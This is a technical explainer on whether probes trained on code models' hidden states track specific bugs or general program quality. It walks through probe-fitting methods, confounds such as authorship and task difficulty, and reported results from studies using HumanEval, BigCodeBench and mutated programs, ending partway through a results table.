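# Do Probes on Code Models Detect Specific Bugs or General Program Quality?

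## What a bug probe measures and two ways to read its score

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers have built probes for many properties of ordinary language, from a word's part of speech to the truth of a sentence. Some newer probes are for computer programs, and their makers hope to tell a working program from a faulty one without running it. This would be useful because language models write a growing share of software, some of it does not do what the user asked for, and the test suites that usually guard against this are often incomplete or missing.

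Such probes usually beat guessing, sometimes by a wide margin. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) found that using their probe to choose among four candidate programs picked the working one more often than using the model's probabilities or its stated confidence. They left open whether the signal comes from the logic of the code or from surface patterns that tend to accompany correct code. A bug, or fault, is a particular part of a program that makes it behave wrongly. General program quality is a property of the whole program, such as clarity, conventional style or the skill of its author. Quality and freedom from bugs go together often enough that a probe could score well by tracking either. Anyone who relies on the probe to catch bugs needs to know which it tracks, because a probe of quality will pass a neat program with one wrong operator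 and flag an ugly program that works.

### From program text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are short strings such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. It then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At every layer $l$ and every token position $i$ it computes a vector of $d$ numbers,

$$h_i^{(l)}(x)\in\mathbb{R}^d,$$

where $x$ is the whole input. This vector is the activation, or hidden state, of that token at that layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. For a program of 100 tokens that makes about 13 million numbers, and a typical probe uses 4,096 of them.

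In the models that this research uses, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the entire program. If the task description comes before the program, it can affect the activation of every token in the program, so the same code can produce different activations under different tasks.

### Fitting a direction

To fit a probe, researchers collect programs and label each one $y=1$ if it passes the tests for its task and $y=0$ if it fails them. They often pair a reference solution, the correct program that the benchmark supplies, with a failing attempt that a language model wrote independently of that solution. They train only the probe and keep the weights of the model under study fixed.

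A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression is the textbook way to find the weights. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activation of the fitting data, which gives a centred activation $\tilde h$, and then compute

$$p(y=1\mid\tilde h)=\sigma(w\cdot\tilde h),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The weight vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and inputs whose activations lie further along it get a higher probability of being correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also describes probes that replace the single set of weights with nonlinear layers, which can extract more but can also memorise more. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*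 (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) used only single directions because they have little capacity to memorise labels.

The mean-difference direction needs no training at all. It is the average activation of the correct programs minus the average activation of the incorrect ones:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{correct}}-\bar h_{\text{incorrect}}.$$

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) preferred the difference-of-means probe to logistic regression for a geometric reason. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its weight vector $w$ to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. This improves accuracy on data like the fitting data, but $w$ no longer points along the truth direction.

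A third recipe uses principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Andy Zou and colleagues brought it into this line of work in *Representation Engineering* (2023). For each pair $j$ one takes the difference $\delta_j$ between the two activations, subtracts the average difference $\bar\delta$, and keeps the direction of largest remaining variation:

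$$v=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\sum_j\big(u\cdot(\delta_j-\bar\delta)\big)^2.$$

Since $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well, a majority vote over labelled examples decides which direction counts as correct. If every $\delta_j$ runs from the incorrect program to the correct one, $\bar\delta$ is exactly the mean-difference direction, so centring subtracts it and leaves only each pair's deviation from the average.

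Whichever recipe produced $v$, a new program $x$ gets the score

$$s(x)=\pm\frac{h(x)\cdot v}{\|v\|},$$

which is the length of its activation's projection onto the direction, with the sign from the majority vote where one was necessary. The score has no built-in threshold between working and faulty. It serves to compare candidates.

None of these formulas has a term for a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two paired methods. Principal component analysis keeps the dominant variation, so it loses the correctness signal if length or formatting varies more than correctness does. The mean difference keeps everything that systematically separates the two groups, including whatever accompanies correctness.

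### Layer, token and prompt

Each layer yields its own direction, so researchers have to choose one. They usually split the tasks into three parts, fit a direction per layer on the first, use the second to pick the layer that best separates correct from incorrect programs, and report accuracy on the third. Picking the layer on the test data inflates the accuracy, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that figure only as an upper bound. For true and false sentences, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found the highest accuracy in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer depends on the material, with true and false statements becoming separable in early layers for simple facts and in much later layers for arithmetic.

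The read-out location is the token position, or set of positions, that supplies the activation. Most studies take the last token. The common alternative is the average over all $T$ tokens, which *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) writes as

$$\bar h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t.$$

Ribeiro and colleagues average activations over the tokens of the response. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also considers probes that take several fixed positions, or the whole sequence of activations, as input. This choice affects what a probe can detect. A naming style leaves traces at many tokens, so it should survive averaging well. A wrong operator occupies only one token, and averaging dilutes its trace unless later tokens carry it too.

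The framing is the wording of the prompt around the program, and Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A neutral framing contains only the task and the code. A concept framing adds the instruction "Consider the amount of correctness in the following code" and ends with an unfinished sentence about that amount, so that the last token falls where an answer would begin. A function framing tells the model to write a correct or an incorrect implementation and then supplies the matching program. Because that instruction reveals the label, this framing can be used to fit a probe but not to test it.

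Framing can greatly change the direction a probe learns. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on bare factual statements and again on the same statements inside a question about their correctness. For the simplest facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. For code, Ribeiro and colleagues found no combination of layer, location and framing that works best everywhere.

### One task from start to finish

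*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python tasks with tests. Task 121 asks for the sum of the odd values at even positions in a list, with positions counted from zero. The largest version of the paper's model, Codex, solved this task in 17% of attempts.

The reference solution is a single line built around a comprehension, Python's shorthand for making one list out of another. It keeps a value only if its position is even (`idx%2==0`) and the value itself is odd (`x%2==1`), and then sums what it has kept. Ribeiro and Devanbu set the reference solution beside a failing solution from a language model. That program loops over `range(1, len(lst), 2)` and adds each odd value it meets to a running total. Because the range starts at 1, the loop visits positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, which are the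 wrong ones. On the three examples in the task description the results are far apart:

| Input list | Required answer | Result of the failing solution |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 8, 7, 1] | 12 | 1 |
| [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | 9 | 6 |
| [30, 13, 24, 321] | 0 | 334 |

Fitting on this pair takes two prompts, each with the task description followed by one of the programs. The model runs once on each prompt without generating anything, and the activations at the last token, at some layer, give two vectors. The direction is computed from the difference between these vectors together with the differences from other tasks. Ribeiro and Devanbu fitted on 15 HumanEval tasks, chose the layer on another 15 and tested on 121. At test time they put each candidate in the concept framing, projected its activation onto the direction and picked the candidate with the highest score.

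On this pair, their probe ranked the correct program higher, but CodeLlama 7B itself, one of the four models in the study, assigned a higher probability to the failing one. Asking for a confidence rating did not put the correct program first either. But the two programs differ in much more than the starting position. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, one uses a comprehension and the other a loop with an accumulator, and they also differ in variable names and in the test for oddness (`%2==1` against `%2 != 0`). The vector difference between the two prompts reflects all of these.

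### What the accuracy figures mean

Three measures recur in this literature. Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct/incorrect pairs in which the correct program scores higher (guessing gives 50%). Selection accuracy is the share of tasks for which the probe picks the one correct program out of four (guessing gives 25%). AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one (guessing gives 0.5). An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the ranking is almost perfectly reversed.

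Pairwise accuracy and selection accuracy are not directly comparable. A probe that wins 80% of its pairwise comparisons would win three independent ones in a row only 51% of the time. The three comparisons within a task share the same correct program, so selection accuracy would tend to be somewhat higher than 51%, but still well below 80%. Selection scores slightly above 25% may also be due to chance. Ribeiro and Devanbu's random picks scored 27.5% on BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark of tasks that call external libraries, and 30.6% on HumanEval. With 121 test tasks, the score from random selection has a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

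Pairwise and selection accuracy compare programs written for the same task. An AUC pooled over many tasks also compares programs from different tasks, so a probe can raise its score by telling easy tasks from hard ones. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) gives evidence that a probe can do this. Its probe predicts whether a model will solve a task from the activation at the end of the prompt, before there is any code that could contain a bug. It reaches an AUC of 0.842 after the linear effect of prompt length is removed.

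### The fault, the quality, or some faults only

The fault reading of a high score is that the probe's direction tracks whatever in the activations corresponds to the part of the program that makes it fail. The quality reading is that the direction tracks properties of the whole program that usually go with correctness, and that the fault itself contributes little. An intermediate, fault-type reading is that the probe responds to real faults, but only to the types in its fitting data. A probe fitted on wrong loop bounds, for example, would not respond to a missing check for an empty list.

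The label alone is not enough to tell which reading is right. Yonatan Belinkov notes in his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that whoever fits a probe has to define the property in advance. Here the property is "passes the tests", and faults, fault types and quality all predict it to some degree. Researchers can distinguish the readings only by changing one of these factors while holding the others constant.

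| Change | Fault reading | Fault-type reading | Quality reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator changes and a correct program now fails | Score falls | Score falls if the fitting data had this type of fault | Score hardly moves |
| A correct program gets a clumsy rewrite that still passes | Score hardly moves | Score hardly moves | Score falls |
| A type of fault appears that the fitting data lacked | Correct programs still score higher | Accuracy drops to about chance | Accuracy holds only if the new faulty programs are also worse written |
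| The program stays fixed and the task changes so that the program is now wrong | Score falls | Score falls if the mismatch is of a familiar type | Score stays about the same |

HumanEval/121 illustrates these predictions. Changing `idx%2==0` to `idx%2!=0` in the reference solution creates a mutant, an edited copy with a bug. The mutant sums odd values at odd positions and returns 1, 6 and 334 on the three examples, as the failing solution does, but it keeps the reference solution's comprehension, variable names and length in characters. Changing the 1 in `range(1, len(lst), 2)` to 0 in the failing solution corrects it while keeping its loop. This gives four programs, one correct and one incorrect in each style. If the probe tracks the fault, both correct programs score above both incorrect ones. If it tracks the style of the reference solution, both comprehensions score above both loops.

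Neither outcome would be quite conclusive. An edit that breaks a program can also make the line look unusual, and the score might fall for that reason. A clumsy rewrite that renames every variable to gibberish and adds pointless steps may disrupt the model's processing of the code, and then even a probe that tracks faults could give the wrong score. A more modest rewrite is therefore a fairer test.

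Testing a probe on new types of fault is a good way to tell whether it detects faults in general or only the types it was trained on, but it is much less useful for ruling out that the probe measures general program quality. Suppose a probe trained only on wrong loop bounds also flags programs with missing checks for empty lists. The probe may detect faults in general, or it may be picking up the habits of a weak model that wrote both sets of programs.

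Changing the task is in principle the cleanest test, because correctness depends on the task and readability does not. If the new task is to sum the odd values at odd positions, the failing solution becomes correct and the reference solution becomes wrong, though neither program has changed. A probe that tracks the fault must then reverse its ranking, while one that tracks readability need not. The prompt must include the task, since otherwise the activations cannot change. The test also doesn't cover faults that are wrong under any task, such as using a variable before it has a value. And a reversal could simply mean that the probe detects a match between words in the description and symbols in the code.

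### Why held-out accuracy cannot choose

Researchers test a probe on held-out programs, which were not used to fit it. This guards against memorisation but not against a confound, which is a property other than the fault that differs between the correct and the faulty programs. The held-out programs come from the same source, so they carry the same confound. Suppose the correct program is the tidier one in 80% of pairs. A probe that responds only to tidiness will then score about 80% on both the fitting pairs and the held-out pairs, and testing it on more pairs from that source will not show that it ignores the fault.

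The mean-difference direction shows the problem in algebra. Let $a$ and $b$ be two directions of length one at right angles, where $a$ reflects the fault and $b$ reflects quality, and suppose that correct programs lie further along them than incorrect programs by $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on average. If nothing else differs, then $v=\alpha a+\beta b$, and the average gap in score between correct and incorrect programs is

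$$\frac{v\cdot v}{\|v\|}=\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2}.$$

The expression is symmetric in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a probe that depends only on the fault ($\beta=0$) can produce the same gap as one that depends only on quality ($\alpha=0$). If the scatter around that gap is also similar, the two probes have the same accuracy.

This has happened with probes trained to separate true sentences from false ones. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same form. On negated statements, such as one that Paris is not in Australia, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The held-out score at layer 4 did not reveal this inversion, which disappeared in the middle layers.

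Marks and Tegmark deliberately created the confound by fitting probes on text that made no factual claims and differed only in whether its last token was likely or unlikely. The probes were still accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95. On datasets where likely statements tended to be false, the probes did worse than chance. Someone who saw only the Spanish result would have mistaken them for truth probes. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes from the probing literature that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control, such as a task with randomised labels or the best classifier that uses only surface differences.

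## Probes trained on working and failing solutions to the same task

A natural way to train a bug probe is to give it a working program and a failing one for each of many tasks, as in the HumanEval/121 example. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess, Devanbu and Nadi (2025) did this with four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: the general-purpose Mistral-7B and the code models Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, OpenCoder-8B and CodeLlama-7B. Their probes were much better than the models' own outputs at picking the working program. But the working program for a task never had the same author as the failing ones, so it is hard to say what the probes learned.

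### Picking one program out of four

The working program in the four-way selection test is always the benchmark's reference solution. For HumanEval, three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-1B and Granite-3.3-2B) each attempted every task ten times, and 151 of the 164 tasks yielded the three failing programs the test needs. BigCodeBench is harder, so Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues took its failing programs from published attempts by Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only one attempt per model was available, so they could use only the 457 of 1,140 tasks that all three models had failed.

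They fitted the direction by principal component analysis at the last token. They repeated the procedure on ten different splits of the tasks, each time using a tenth of the tasks to fit the direction and another tenth to choose the layer.

The probe was compared with two kinds of baseline, token probability and stated confidence. Token probability is the log-probability that the model assigns to the program's tokens, averaged so that long programs are not at a disadvantage. For stated confidence, the model either rated the program's correctness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" or answered a true/false question about it. The table gives the better of these two stated-confidence results for each model. All figures are selection accuracies in per cent.

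| Benchmark and model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (random choice: 27.5) | | | |
| Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 |
| OpenCoder | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 |
| HumanEval (random choice: 30.6) | | | |
| Mistral | 21.3 | 40.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen | 36.8 | 7.0 | 60.7 |
| CodeLlama | 21.3 | 28.9 | 41.4 |
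| OpenCoder | 36.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The probe beats the best alternative (counting random choice as one) in all eight comparisons, by 7.5 to 28.8 percentage points, and every difference is statistically significant. The range usually quoted for this study is 41% to 63%, but the 63% comes from a different Qwen probe. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues trained that probe on five small tasks invented by another language model, and it did slightly better on HumanEval than the probe trained on HumanEval itself.

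Choosing the layer by test accuracy instead of validation score would have added 3 to 7 points on BigCodeBench and 4 to 13 on HumanEval. HumanEval leaves only 15 pairs for choosing a layer, so a single pair changes a layer's validation score by almost 7 points. Accuracy also depends on which tasks are in the fitting set. For Mistral on BigCodeBench, it had a standard deviation of 10.6 points across the ten splits.

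### Who wrote the working program

Every correct answer is the reference solution and a language model wrote every wrong one, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting who wrote the code. Testing on new tasks doesn't help, because their correct and wrong answers come from the same two sources. The validation step doesn't help either, because it will favour whichever layer best separates reference solutions from model-written code.

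The token-probability column suggests that the models do register this difference. On BigCodeBench, token probability picks the reference solution about 5% of the time, while random choice would pick it more than a quarter of the time. A measure unrelated to correctness would score near the random figure, so the models must systematically assign lower probability to the reference solutions than to the model-written ones. A direction that tracked how surprising a program is could therefore do well on this test, provided the sign step made surprising programs score high. Marks and Tegmark deliberately produced the same kind of confound with likely and unlikely text. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues do not report how often the reference solution was the *least* probable of the four, which would show how well this cue works by itself. The cue is weaker on HumanEval, where two models score below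 the random figure and two above it.

General polish is a less convincing explanation than authorship. The failing HumanEval programs come from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and the failing BigCodeBench programs from much stronger ones, so a probe that responded to polish should score higher on HumanEval. Averaged over the four models, the probes scored 49% on HumanEval and 53% on BigCodeBench. The comparison is rough because the BigCodeBench probes were fitted on three times as many pairs, but it doesn't support the idea that the probes simply favor code from the stronger programmer.

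A clean control would pair each failing program with a passing program by the same model, rather than with the reference solution. The BigCodeBench set has no such pairs from its three source models, because it contains only tasks that all three failed. In their 2026 follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues instead made the failing program by editing the reference solution.

### Ranking a model's own programs

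In one experiment, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues had each model write ten programs for every test task, then ranked them with a probe on the same model. They wanted to see whether the probe is useful, but the experiment also controls for authorship, because the same model wrote all ten programs. If the probe only detects whether a program came from the author of the reference solutions, its ranking should be no better than random order.

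The baseline is direct pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. For a ranked list, the measure is the share of tasks for which at least one of the top $k$ programs passes, with $k$ from 1 to 5. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues report that their best probe improved on direct pass@1 by an average of 21.3% on HumanEval, compared with 17.7% for RankEF, a separate ranking model trained on the test results of thousands of sampled programs. On BigCodeBench, the gains were 51.1% for the best probe and 32.5% for random selection.

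Random selection almost certainly improves the success rate because a list of several programs has several chances to include one that works. Suppose one of the ten programs works. A random pick finds it 10% of the time, and a random list of five contains it 50% of the time. The average over lists of one to five programs is 30%, three times the rate for a single pick, even though random selection uses no information about the programs.

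The paper does not explain how it computed its average gains, but they cannot come from the top-ranked programs alone. On BigCodeBench, Qwen's direct attempts solved 7.4% of tasks and OpenCoder's solved 11.4%, while a random pick from each model's ten programs solved only 5.7% and 7.6%. The random picks probably did worse because the ten programs were generated at a temperature of 1, for variety, and the direct attempt at a safer 0.2. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. On HumanEval, the first picks of the probe fitted on that benchmark did 3.5% worse than the direct attempt on average, and its lists of five did 38% better. The reported average gain of 21.3% lies between these, as an average over the five list lengths should.

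The fair comparison is therefore between the probe's lists and random lists of the same length. On BigCodeBench, the gain was 51.1% for the probe and 32.5% for random selection, so the probe's lists contained a working program roughly 14% more often ($1.511/1.325\approx1.14$). If it holds up, this is a real advantage, but it is much smaller than the headline suggests and comes from the best of three fitting sources.

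First picks are the strictest test because the length of the list can't help. The table below converts the reported percentages into numbers of tasks and adds them up across the four models. MBPP+ is a benchmark of beginner-level Python tasks, and a language model generated the synthetic set.

| Method of choosing the first pick | Authors of the fitting pairs (working / failing) | HumanEval, working picks out of 484 | BigCodeBench, working picks out of 1,468 |
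|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 260 | 68 |
| Token probability | none | 278 | 65 |
| RankEF | separate training set | 274 | 79 |
| Probe fitted on the same benchmark | reference / other models | 273 | 51 |
| Probe fitted on MBPP+ | reference / GPT-4 | 199 | 76 |
| Probe fitted on the synthetic set | one model wrote both | 288 | 81 |

On BigCodeBench, the probes that had picked the reference solution more than half the time found fewer working programs than random choice with all four models. On HumanEval they found slightly more overall, but only because of Qwen, where they solved 25 more tasks than random choice. With OpenCoder they solved 16 fewer. The direct attempts solved 290 HumanEval tasks, more than the first picks of any method in the table.

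Token probability's score rose by as much as the probe's fell. On BigCodeBench it went from far below random choice to about level with it, and on HumanEval it did slightly better than the probe fitted on that benchmark. Its very low score on the four-way test therefore had a lot to do with who had written the candidates, and the probe's good score on that test probably did too.

Results from the synthetic set are consistent with this. Llama-3.2-11B wrote both the working and the failing programs in that set, so a probe trained on it can't learn to separate them by author. On BigCodeBench, these probes were poor at picking the reference solution, with accuracies from 12% to 33%, but they were the best at ranking a model's own programs. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues noticed the reversal and suggested that a model's correctness signal may be more consistent on programs it wrote itself. Authorship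 could explain at least part of the reversal even if the signal is no more consistent on those programs.

The MBPP+ probes fit this account less well. They were also trained on pairs of a reference solution and a model's failing attempt, yet they did slightly better than random choice on BigCodeBench and much worse than it on HumanEval. The BigCodeBench totals are small because GPT-4o and the other two strong models had failed these tasks. A total of 68 could easily be eight higher or lower by chance. The ranking experiment used only one of the ten splits, and Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues say that few of its comparisons were statistically significant.

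Poor ranking would not prove that the activations lack information about faults, either. Take the mean-difference direction $v=\alpha a+\beta b$ from the previous section, but let $b$ now reflect authorship. On reference/failing pairs the average gap in score is $\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2}$. On a model's own programs the author is always the same, so the gap along $b$ disappears and what remains is

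$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2}}.$$

If $\beta=3\alpha$, the gap falls from about $3.2\alpha$ to $0.32\alpha$, even though $a$ separates working from failing programs as well as before. Any variation along $b$ among the model's own programs still adds noise to the score. Fitting the probe on programs by a single author avoids the problem.

### Classifiers fitted on a model's own attempts

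Earlier the same year, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) had done this in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*. Five code models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters wrote ten programs for every task in three benchmarks: HumanEval, 500 short Python problems from MBPP, and DevEval, whose 1,825 tasks require a function that fits into an existing software project. Tests determined whether each program was correct. The classifier, OPENIA, is a small neural network with two hidden layers. It takes the last-layer activation of the last token the model generated and labels each program as correct or incorrect, instead of ranking candidates.

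On held-out tasks from the same benchmark, OPENIA classified 73% to 79% of programs correctly. Bui and colleagues also trained two classifiers on the program text alone, using vectors from CodeBERT and CodeT5+, which are smaller models pre-trained on code. These classifiers aren't given the task description, so they can check whether a program does what the task asks only by inferring the task from the code. For the DeepSeek Coder and Code Llama models, the better text classifier was right for 66% to 70% of programs, 5 to 11 points below OPENIA. The reported scores imply that half of Code Llama 7B's test programs were correct, so chance accuracy was 50%. On those programs, the text classifier scored 70% and OPENIA 75%, so a classifier without the task description achieved 20 of OPENIA's 25 points above chance.

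In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) from the same group addressed the fixed choice of layer and token. They had found that the best choice differs between models. For DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder it was the last token of the whole response, which usually includes an explanation after the code, and for Code Llama it was the last token of the code itself. Their classifier, AutoProbe, learns what to read. It collects the activations of four tokens (the first and last of the response and the first and last of the code) at regularly spaced layers, stacks them as the rows of a matrix $H$, and gives the activation at layer $l$ and position $i$ a weight

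$$\alpha_{l,i}=\mathrm{softmax}(HW_a+b_a)_{l,i}.$$

The softmax produces positive weights that sum to one. AutoProbe multiplies each activation by its weight, combines the results into one vector and passes that to a classifier. Training adjusts $W_a$ and $b_a$ together with the classifier. In a test on MBPP with CodeGemma-7B, the learned weights raised the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0.69 to 0.76. Reading every token instead of four gave a lower score and used eighteen times as much memory.

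In a harder test, classifiers trained on MBPP programs are applied to HumanEval programs written by the same model. The next table gives the results as percentages. The column for the more common label shows the accuracy of always predicting that label, calculated from the published counts of correct and incorrect programs. The last column is for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that read the task and the program and judged whether the program was correct.

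| Model that wrote the programs | More common label | Better text classifier | OPENIA | AutoProbe | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 53 | 50 | 66 | 63 | 93 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 79 | 66 | 65 | 71 | 94 |
| Code Llama 7B | 61 | 63 | 69 | 68 | 97 |
| Code Llama 13B | 59 | 62 | 64 | 68 | 95 |
| Magicoder 7B | 73 | 54 | 56 | 69 | 94 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 56 | 59 | 61 | 65 | 91 |

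For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, calling every program correct would have beaten both classifiers. For the other four models, AutoProbe is 7 to 10 points better than giving the same answer for every program, which is evidence of a modest signal shared between the two benchmarks. The o4-mini column shows how much better a model can do by reading the same tasks and programs.

AutoProbe's accuracies are higher on DevEval, at 76% to 87%, but always answering "incorrect" would do about as well, because 75% to 88% of the programs there fail. F1 scores weighted by class size are more informative, because a constant answer gets no credit for the smaller class. For Code Llama 7B, OPENIA's weighted F1 on DevEval was 0.79, and always answering "incorrect" would have scored about 0.7.

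Among the tasks with less lopsided labels, AutoProbe scored highest on security, where it labelled 82% to 91% of programs correctly. The security labels come from Bandit and CodeQL, tools that search source code for known dangerous patterns, so a program can be labelled insecure because of one visible construct. The text classifiers also did well, and the better of the two labelled 78% to 86% of programs correctly. These results are little evidence that AutoProbe can detect logic errors, which may leave no recognizable pattern in the text.

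However, OPENIA also catches failures other than crashes. Bui and colleagues broke its results down by type of failure. The largest group was 825 programs that failed a test assertion, usually because they returned a wrong answer, and OPENIA's F1 score for labelling these as incorrect was 0.82. It was 0.86 for 36 programs that used an undefined variable or attribute. If the classifier had relied on detecting code that crashes, the gap between these scores should have been much wider.

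### What a single author leaves mixed together

When every program comes from one model, a classifier can't rely on differences between that model's code and a reference solution written by someone else. But if it classifies programs from many tasks together, it can still score well by telling easy tasks from hard ones, as probes that predict success before any code exists must do.

In an example from Vu and colleagues, an MBPP task asks for a function that checks whether a number is the *difference* of two squares. Code Llama, DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder all wrote nearly the same pair of nested loops, which tested for the *sum* of two squares instead. AutoProbe labelled all three programs incorrect, while OPENIA labelled only Code Llama's incorrect. AutoProbe may have detected the mismatch between "difference" in the task and the plus sign in the code, or it may have learned that these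 models tend to fail at small number puzzles. Telling which would require changing the plus to a minus, making any other repairs the function needs, and checking whether AutoProbe's label changed.

Ranking a model's own programs within each task rules out the second explanation, because all ten candidates answer the same task. It is the better of the two tests, and the only one in this group of studies that holds both author and task constant. But ten attempts at one task still differ in many ways besides the fault. They may use different algorithms, and some are longer or more roundabout than others. At a temperature of 1, an unlucky early token can lead the model to write code that is both clumsy and wrong. Quality and correctness are then correlated even among one model's attempts at one task.

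Working programs may also be more typical than failing ones. If a model usually solves a task, its failing attempts are the unusual ones, so a probe that measured how typical a program is would rank them well without representing any bug. Token probability is a crude measure of typicality, and on HumanEval the programs it ranked first were as good as those ranked first by the probe fitted on that benchmark. On BigCodeBench, where typical attempts fail, choosing by token probability was no better than choosing at random.

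## Probes trained on programs that differ by a single fault

Researchers can remove most of the incidental differences between working and failing programs by breaking a working program with one small edit, so that both versions share an author, a style and nearly all their text. For their August 2026 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues built thousands of such pairs, expecting them to give a sharper correctness direction. The resulting direction was good at telling a program from its broken copy. They also tested it on picking the working program out of four independent candidates. On HumanEval, it did slightly worse than the direction fitted on failing attempts, and on BigCodeBench it did worse than guessing.

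### Breaking a program by rule

Software testers call such a broken copy a mutant, and the rule for making it a mutation operator. They normally use mutants to check a test suite, because a suite that still passes after a plus is changed to a minus isn't testing the code well. Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 operators, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic and comparison (6 operators) | `a + b` becomes `a - b` or just `a`; `a` becomes `a + 1`; `a == b` becomes `a != b`; a bitwise "or" becomes a bitwise "and"; `x` becomes `-x` |
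| Variables and constants (5) | `x = 5` becomes `x = 6`; `return x` becomes `return 0`, or the reverse; `a = b` becomes `a = c`; `Node()` becomes `None` |
| Control flow and logic (9) | a statement disappears; `a and b` becomes `a or b` or just `a`; `if x` becomes `if not x`; `not x` becomes `x`; `if a` becomes `if True`; `return x` becomes `return None`, `return True` or `return False` |

The generator parses each reference solution into a syntax tree, infers the types of its values and applies a mutation operator only where the types allow it. Without this check, it could put a minus sign between two strings, and the immediate crash would fail the tests and count as a bug like any other. The generator found something to mutate in 1,135 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks and 143 of HumanEval's 164. The most common edit was deleting a statement on BigCodeBench (about 31% of mutants) and changing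 a constant on HumanEval (about 27%).

Some edits don't break the program, so Ribeiro and colleagues ran every mutant against the benchmark's tests and kept only those that failed, which testers call killed mutants. This left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval, or about 25 and 32 per task. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) introduced an earlier dataset, buggy-HumanEval, to test whether models could finish a program whose opening lines contained a bug. It used the same filter but only one kind of edit, swapping an operator for its opposite. Longer programs are more likely to contain an operator that can be swapped, and the chosen solutions averaged 8.2 lines while the others averaged 2.9. Ribeiro and colleagues used more kinds of edit, so they could include most of the short solutions too.

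Ribeiro and colleagues then used a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to rewrite each killed mutant without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming its variables. This was meant to stop a probe from relying on surface features of the mutants. A rewrite could accidentally repair the program or break it in a new way, so they reran the tests and kept only rewrites that failed in the same way as the original mutant. About a third of the BigCodeBench rewrites (9,585, covering 593 tasks) and just over a quarter of the HumanEval rewrites (1,262, covering 66 tasks) met this condition.

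### Good at spotting mutants, poor at choosing solutions

Ribeiro and colleagues fitted a mean-difference direction, again using a tenth of the tasks. By default they used one mutant per task, which gives roughly 110 fitting pairs on BigCodeBench and 14 on HumanEval. They tested the direction on single-fault pairs from new tasks. They also repeated the four-candidate choice test they had used for directions fitted on failing attempts.

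The paper does not report what guessing would score on the single-fault pairs. The test set has one mutant per task, so the probe chooses between two programs and guessing gives 50%. When the pairs include rewrites, guessing gives 50% if the reference solution is compared with the mutant and its rewrite separately, and 33% if it must outscore both. Guessing among four candidates gives 25%.

The figures below are percentages, averaged over the four models and all combinations of framing and read-out location. Those in brackets use the layer that did best on the test data, so they are upper bounds.

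| Fitting pairs | Four candidates, BigCodeBench | Four candidates, HumanEval | New single-fault pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing attempts, same benchmark as the test | 56.7 (61.6) | 52.8 (61.7) | not run |
| BigCodeBench single-fault pairs | 19.6 (36.8) | 29.8 (43.1) | 83.3 (86.4) |
| The same with rewrites | 19.0 (36.7) | 30.0 (43.0) | 81.7 (84.3) |
| HumanEval single-fault pairs | 22.2 (38.9) | 47.6 (57.3) | 71.6 (78.9) |
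| The same with rewrites | 21.3 (37.1) | 48.5 (57.9) | 71.1 (78.5) |

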